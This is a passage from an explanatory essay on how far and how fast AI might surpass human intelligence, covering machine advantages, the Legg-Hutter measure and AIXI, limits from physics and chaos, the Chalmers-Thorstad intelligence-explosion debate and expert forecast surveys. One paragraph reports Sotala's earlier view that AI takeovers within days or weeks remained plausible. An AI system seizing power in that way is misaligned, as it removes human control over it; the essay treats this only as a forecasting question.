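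Machines could also consider more factors at once. According to Klein, people's mental simulations tend to involve at most about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is small. One professor tracked inflation, unemployment and exchange rates, and predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the move to a market system. Less skilled experts named only inflation and unemployment, and couldn't simulate what would happen. Computer models already handle tens of thousands of variables, though combining different kinds of knowledge in one model is much harder than adding more variables of the same kind.

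Some of these expectations have held up well. Sotala suggested that a system that learns to recognize promising steps, combined with a program that checks proofs, might become superhuman at mathematics, and the 2026 results came from systems broadly of this kind. He also hoped that machines would learn from less data than people need, but so far developers have mostly done the opposite. Erdil notes that leading systems use far more data than a person receives, and takes this as a sign that the brain still has better algorithms for many tasks.

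### Speed, memory and copies

Genewein and colleagues stress that digital systems have advantages that grow with more compute. The most familiar are speed, memory, copying and shared learning.

Speed is the easiest machine advantage to measure. Erdil notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in 10 seconds and then answer complex questions about them fairly accurately. A person reading 250 words a minute needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the machine is about 1,200 times as fast. Digital memory is exact and easy to enlarge, but a system that can retrieve a stored fact may still fail to recognize when it is relevant.

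A company can copy a trained model as fast as it can copy a file, and then needs only enough chips to run it. People can't copy their skills this way, and training another surgeon takes more than a decade. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, it would grow by a factor of 10 billion. Genewein and colleagues note that for every AI instance that can run today, developers could then hypothetically run more instances than there are people. They add that the real number might be much lower, because better models may each need more computation and companies may spend the extra compute on research or simulations.

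Copies of a model can also share what one of them learns, if developers gather that experience and train it into the weights all the copies use. Until then, the copies can share only notes. Human experts have to teach each other through speech and writing.

These advantages allow a group to be superhuman even if each member is only as good as a capable person. Sotala uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a mind that thinks faster than people, a collective of many smaller minds, and a mind that is better in quality. A million copies could search every promising branch of a problem, each reading different papers. A human organisation could in principle do the same, but it would have to recruit, pay and coordinate a million specialists.

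A million copies of a model wouldn't be a million times as useful as one, partly because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose many copies estimate the same quantity and someone averages their answers. If their errors were independent, the average would keep improving as more copies joined. But if any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average can never be more accurate than the average of four independent estimators, however many copies there are. Developers could reduce the overlap by using different models or giving the copies different information.

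The other calculation concerns work that has to happen in order. If 5% of the time a project takes goes to steps that each depend on the one before, unlimited copies can finish the project at most 20 times as fast, because those steps still take the same amount of time. Faster thinking would shorten only some of them. Copies therefore help most with problems that split into many separate attempts with a reliable check, such as searching for a proof.

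### A measure of intelligence without people in it

Human comparisons can't define how much room exists above every human. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who later co-wrote the report by Genewein and colleagues, proposed a measure in 2007 that doesn't mention people. They had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and summarised them as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

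Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a simulated world, that gives the agent observations and rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that could produce μ. The sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate, and each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight.

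Suppose there were only three environments, with invented scores for two agents.

| Shortest program | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.288 | 0.266 |

Agent B does better in two of the three environments, but A gets the higher total because it does better in the simplest one. The weighting reflects a preference for simple explanations. It also answers a common objection to general intelligence, based on the theorem that no method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. The theorem is true, but an equal average counts worlds of pure noise as heavily as worlds with regular laws, like ours.

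Hutter also defined the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across all of them. Its prediction method, which Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s, needs little data. If the shortest program for the source of a sequence of zeros and ones is K bits long, the method's total expected squared error is at most about 0.35 × K, however long the sequence is. For a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most about 350, so the average error per digit approaches zero as the sequence grows.

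AIXI is an upper bound on this measure, and its definition doesn't refer to the human level, so Genewein and colleagues treat it as the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence. But nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to determine which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

Restricting AIXI to short programs doesn't help much. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, which is less text than a 13-letter word. Even at one operation per program, checking them all for a single step would take as much computation as the top of Erdil's range for all the computation developers had used by early 2025. Practical systems have to find good explanations without trying all the bad ones, and AIXI provides no estimate of how quickly engineers will learn to do that.

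The score isn't fully objective either, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave stupidly or give almost any agent a near-perfect score. The theory precisely defines what it means to do better than people overall, but it can't measure how much better a buildable machine could be.

### Limits from physics, complexity and logic

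The physical limits on thinking machines seem to be far above what the brain achieves. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain uses roughly 20 watts, which would allow about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and each had to erase a thousand bits, the limit would still allow about 7,000 times as many operations on the same power. A data centre can also use millions of times as much power as a brain.

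Signal speed leaves even more room for improvement. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so they take 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. Physical limits may well constrain how much hardware people can afford to build and power, but they give no reason to expect a barrier at human performance.

Limits from computational complexity look more serious. Computer scientists have identified thousands of problems, called NP-complete, and have strong reasons to think that no efficient method solves every case of them. One is deciding whether a delivery route below a given length can visit every city on a list. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about two years. Faster hardware barely helps. If each added item doubles the work, a computer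 a thousand times faster can handle only 10 more items.

This kind of hardness applies to worst cases and exact answers. Real maps have structure, and in 2006 a program found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a circuit. A delivery company would also accept a route 1% longer than the best. Narayanan notes that researchers usually work on easier, approximate versions of NP-complete problems for this reason. Cryptography is the main exception, since designers choose problems that are hard in nearly every case. A superintelligence might be unable to break a well-designed cipher by computation and have to exploit a user's carelessness instead.

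Complexity limits apply to people as much as to machines, and some of them rest on conjectures. One such conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, holds that one standard NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations of it produced by AI systems. If a refutation holds up, there are faster methods than most computer scientists expected, though they could still be far too slow to use.

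Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people can see the truth of such statements and therefore surpass any machine. But a person can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody can be sure of that for a very complicated system, including their own reasoning. Turing's result shows that no program can analyse every other program correctly, but it does not rule out one that analyses useful programs better than any engineer.

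### How far ahead anyone can see

Chaos limits prediction more directly. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every 1.5 days, a forecast stays useful for

1.5 × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error) days.

A thousandfold improvement in measurement is almost exactly ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024. It therefore buys about 15 more days of forecast.

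| Gain in measurement accuracy | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 5 |
| 1,000 times | 15 |
| 1,000,000 times | 30 |
| 1,000,000,000 times | 45 |

Each additional two weeks of forecasting requires another thousandfold improvement. More intelligence doesn't change this, because even a perfect model of the weather would have to start from imperfect measurements. The table understates the difficulty, since errors in small features such as individual clouds can double much faster. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala's draft quotes, concludes that limits on prediction put a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions.

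The limit is real, but people may be far below it in many subjects. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best amateurs, called superforecasters, predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead. Sotala doubts that they did so by considering vastly more factors, since some spent only a few hours a day on many questions. Evidently, when poor reasoning is the main source of error, modest improvements in method can let people forecast much further ahead. But for events three to five years away, accuracy fell towards chance, and nobody knows how much of that decline a better forecaster could avoid.

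The range of things that can be predicted also changes. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until better theory and instruments revealed patterns that had always been there. A machine might find undiscovered patterns in other subjects, but there may be none to find in share prices, because traders quickly act on any pattern they notice, which tends to erase it.

Long forecasts are often unnecessary. Sotala points out that expert game players can't compute a winning plan from the first move, but still beat novices by responding better. He rejects the fictional image of a mastermind who has planned for everything. A machine could outperform people by noticing changes sooner and correcting mistakes faster, even if it couldn't predict any further ahead than they can.

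### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who later created ARC-AGI, argued in 2017 that people who expect an explosion of machine intelligence misunderstand intelligence. In his view, it can't exist apart from a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and a person who grows up without language or teaching will never do science. Most of what people can achieve comes from civilisation, through books, tools and institutions. Improving one brain would then be like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory, because the rest of the factory would soon limit output.

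He added that science already improves itself, since better instruments and theories help produce the next ones. Yet he thought it progressed at a roughly constant rate while the number of researchers grew exponentially. He saw little reason to expect an intelligence explosion from one machine if the combined intelligence of a civilisation doesn't produce one.

This is a strong argument against the idea that a brilliant program could transform the world while sealed off from it, but a weaker one against machines that already use the same books, software and instruments as people. Such machines can absorb a civilisation's knowledge more easily than a child can, and a large population of copies could develop its own tools and specialisms. Even if machines depend on their environment, they may still be able to do better in it than today's best people.

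Evidence from people suggests that greater ability keeps leading to greater achievement, even near the top of the human range. Sotala's draft cites an American study that followed more than 5,000 exceptionally able young people for decades. About 1% of the general population had earned a patent, compared with 3.8% of the bottom quarter of the top 1% in ability and 7.5% of its top quarter. Among people selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level, 19% had. Schooling and ambition may explain part of the difference, and the data don't cover ability far above that of the best person.

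### Returns to better thinking

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers gave one of the clearest arguments that machines could far surpass people. He argued that if people build a human-level machine by a method they can extend, such as programming, they can extend it to build a machine more intelligent than any person. That machine will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a still better one. As long as each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence, repeating this step leads to a system as far above the best person as that person is above a mouse.

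Chalmers names several things that could stop this sequence, including a ceiling on intelligence, diminishing returns, war, and a decision not to proceed. He thinks diminishing returns are unlikely near the human level, because small differences between people can have large effects. For example, Alan Turing's brain wasn't very different from an average one, yet he helped invent the computer.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, made the case for diminishing returns in 2024. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require rapid growth to continue for a long time, and he thinks such a strong claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. Research tends to get harder, and progress is often limited by its slowest part. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only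 steady gains on particular tasks. On his view, Turing's example shows that one able person can matter a great deal at the right moment, but not that every later step will bring the same return.

Suppose the first machine to pass people is 10% better than the best person on some agreed scale. The table shows what follows from two assumptions about the machines that this first one leads to.

| Assumption | After 5 generations | After 25 generations | Eventual limit |
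|---|---|---|---|
| Each is 10% better than the last | 1.6 times the best person | 10.8 times | none |
| Each gain is four-fifths of the last | 1.34 times | 1.50 times | 1.5 times |

Machines could end up well above people even if Thorstad's objection is entirely right, as the second row shows. Diminishing returns limit how far a process goes, but they imply a ceiling at the human level only if the gains run out there. Chalmers' conclusion, however, depends on every step succeeding, and a few early successes wouldn't show which row machines were following, because the totals after two generations are still close, at 1.21 and 1.18.

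Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year while computers became exponentially faster. This is linear growth in rating, which seems to support Thorstad, but exponential growth in the odds of winning. "Orders of magnitude more intelligent" has no clear meaning without a unit of intelligence, and neither side has one that works across many kinds of thinking.

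### Possible and quick are different claims

A machine could pass the best people in a subject and then take a century to get much further. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Bostrom's book, summarises how he classifies the transition from human-level machines to superintelligence as slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Bostrom models the rate of improvement as the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows tenfold while each improvement becomes ten times as hard, the rate stays the same.

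The arguments from biology, physics and AIXI concern only whether abilities above the human level are possible, and they would hold equally well if progress took a thousand years. Chaos limits how much extra intelligence could achieve in some subjects, however quickly it arrived. To argue about speed, researchers need to measure how much each unit of research adds, how much of that research AI can do, and how long the remaining experiments take.

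The two versions of Sotala's paper differ on how quickly a machine could become superhuman. In the 2016 draft, he found no practical lower bound on the time this would take, beyond obvious physical ones, and concluded that takeovers within days or weeks remained plausible. In the revised abstract, he doesn't repeat that claim and says only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, though in the paper itself he holds that a relatively brief rise can't be ruled out. The change was sensible, because having no proof that the rise must take years is weak evidence that it could take days.

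## What experts forecast for each kind of task

The arguments about room above the human level don't provide dates, so researchers who want dates mostly ask experts. AI Impacts, which compiled the histories of machines passing people at games, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the newest survey, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

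### Dates for single tasks

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts describes concrete tasks and asks when machines will be able to do each one. Some respondents estimate when the chance of success will reach a given level, such as 50%, and others estimate the chance of success by a given year. For its headline dates, AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, averages the curves, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

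The year when the average probability reaches 50% can hide deep disagreement. If half the respondents were sure machines would manage a task within 10 years and the other half were sure it would take 100, the average would reach 50% by year 10.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2023 results in 2024 in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The table combines dates from that paper with others reported by VentureBeat and by Gizmodo in *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

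| Task | Kind of work | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Build a payment website from scratch | intellectual | 2028 |
| Download a language model and train it further | intellectual | 2028 |
| Write a song that passes for a popular musician's | creative | 2028 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | creative | before 2030 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | physical | about 2040 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | intellectual | about 2045 |
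| Solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | intellectual | about 2050 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical questions, including the Riemann hypothesis. The dates for intellectual tasks span more than 20 years, and the dates for creative and physical tasks fall within that range. Respondents thought machines would wire a house before they did publishable mathematics, the opposite of the order Moravec's paradox suggests.

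In the newest survey round, the forecast date for machines solving a Millennium-type problem moved back slightly, to about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Yet respondents in the same round expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since people hardly ever solve such problems either, and different respondents get different tasks. But they suggest that researchers don't derive their general forecasts from their forecasts for specific tasks.

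### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asks about the general human level in two ways. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation seems to be a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

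| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and couldn't explain it. They note that only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations comes after several about particular jobs, and thinking about a surgeon's working day may bring obstacles to mind. Some people may also have answered when companies would actually replace their workers, although the question was only about when they could.

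Newspapers have mostly quoted the earlier date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both questions from the 2023 round and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This summarises respondents' beliefs more fairly, but it isn't necessarily more accurate than either of the two original answers, which differ by decades.

The survey's sample is another reason to doubt its forecasts. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility of the opposite bias, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

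Each round also surveys different people, so the forecast dates can change without anyone changing their mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) avoided this by surveying 49 of the 2016 respondents again in 2019. Several of their dates for near-term milestones had moved earlier, but their combined date for machines outdoing people at every task had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, this delay could easily be chance.

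### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public, and it can score most of the answers within a few years.

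The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts from April and May 2026 of METR's time horizon for software tasks at an 80% success rate.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The median expert's answers imply a sharp slowdown in the horizon's growth. The horizon stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had recently been doubling about every four months. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which would take one doubling about every seven months, and 8 hours in 2030, which would then take more than two years per doubling.

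The experts expected AGI to arrive much later than AI that can do eight-hour software tasks. The institute defined AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it did. The median superforecaster said 2047.

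Experts' forecasts here also vary widely around the median. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports earlier forecasts of whether AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave this an 81% chance, and the least optimistic quarter gave it 30%. The same two groups expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50% and 10%, respectively, of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040.

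#### The dispute over the scenarios

In its first survey, in 2025, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It could also make a song as good as a major label's, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes.

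Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that this is a lot of progress for the lowest option. He argues that no option matched the view that AI would stagnate, and that seeing such ambitious scenarios could push everyone's answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents had to pick the scenario that matched best, so those who expected slower progress could still choose the lowest one, and that other questions covered a wider range. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard has the stronger case on the wording, because only a second version of the question could show how much it mattered, and the answers to AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations show that wording can matter a great deal.

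Uneven progress has since exposed another weakness. In the slow scenario, AI systems rarely solve difficult problems in new ways, and they exceeded that level in mathematics in 2026. Yet in November of that year, language models directing a simulated robot still nearly always failed to load a dishwasher. The institute had told respondents to judge progress as a whole, but that judgment depends on how much weight each person gives to mathematics and to household tasks.

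The second criticism was that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster could answer 23% because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, or because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would. Murphy defended the method because it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on a question that has no factual answer. But in December 2025 Bouchard recorded that the institute had reworded the result as a share of panellists, which was the right correction.

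### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks in June 2022 from Hypermind, a forecasting company.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 13% | 50% |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70% | 67% |

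The forecasters badly underestimated how well machines would do in mathematics, underestimated their knowledge by less, and slightly overestimated their resistance to trick pictures. Four results are too few to establish a pattern, but the surveys' forecasts were also least accurate in mathematics.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports AI Impacts' first survey, gives forecasts for when AI will be able to write high-school essays (2026), write bestselling books (2049) and perform surgery (2053). Respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in about 43 years, or around 2059, but GPT-6 Astra produced solutions to Erdős problems of roughly that standard in 2026. Essays also came a little early, since GPT-5 got full marks for writing in 2025 on the test battery by Hendrycks and colleagues.

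The same respondents seem to have been too optimistic about laundry. They expected a robot to fold it as well and as fast as a shop worker within about six years. Four years after that deadline, the language models in the humanoid test couldn't even load a washing machine, although a purpose-built folding machine might do better.

If the Riemann proof counts, a Millennium-type problem was solved almost three decades before the date forecast in the newest survey. Todd thinks OpenAI's work on Navier-Stokes probably qualifies too. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

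Todd is also on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and scored several of its forecasts in October 2026. His own forecasts were higher than most in the first two rows of the table.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | passed by spring 2026 |
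| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Corrections to faulty FrontierMath problems in June 2026 may have contributed to the first result, but nothing similar explains the second. Todd blames two of his own mistakes. He assumed that growth would slow partway to its pre-2024 rate, and he treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a benchmark as equivalent to one from 2% to 4%. Near the bottom of an S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to about 20%.

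He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters, including Todd, had rightly expected little effect on economic output and employment by this date.

#### Whether the errors run one way

Most of these forecasts were too slow, but the comparison favours that finding because a long-range forecast checked after a few years can only be shown to be too slow, not too fast. For example, a milestone expected in 2050 may already have been reached, but it can't be called late until then. Forecasts whose dates have passed give a fairer test, and their results are more mixed. They were far too slow for mathematics and programming, a little slow for the use of AI at work, and too fast for laundry.

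In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved earlier in all three repeats, by 2, 12 and 5 years. Forecasters who make full use of what they know shouldn't be able to guess which way they will revise next, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that respondents react too slowly to new evidence. Three moves could still be luck, especially since the sample changed between surveys.

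### What judgement adds to a trend line

A curve fitted to benchmark results covers only what the benchmarks measure. People can also allow for the messier parts of work, and may do so best for work they know. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic staff, 91% expected the first and over half expected the second. Many American jobs are physical, which explains part of the difference. Workers also know about the exceptions, favours and broken equipment in their own jobs, though they may overestimate how hard they are to replace.

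Forecasters can also estimate ability and adoption separately. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance that it would then take less than ten years for AI to do even half of them in practice. It lists obstacles that could hold back progress, including a shortage of chips, poor long-term memory, and slower improvement near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from. METR's chart includes none of these obstacles, so forecasters have to judge how much weight to give each one.

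Even forecasts built on trends need such decisions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would. In August they reported that their dates had hardly changed. After METR's investigation at Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. Until then, even the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These forecasts are likely to change again, because they moved this far on one report and METR had called its own estimate uncertain.

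Forecasts about what happens after machines match people have the weakest basis. In the 2016 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outdoing people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would within 30. Only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more likely right than wrong, while half thought it unlikely. These are opinions about the theoretical arguments that Chalmers and Thorstad dispute, and a survey adds little evidence for or against them.

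No respondent has observed a system that is superhuman at thinking in general, so none has had the repeated, clear feedback that turns experience into expertise. Knowing how neural networks work helps a researcher judge next year's models, but there is no record of how systems far above human level behave. Respondents don't even agree on what would count as such a system. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, in which 5.9% said that superintelligence already existed and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years.
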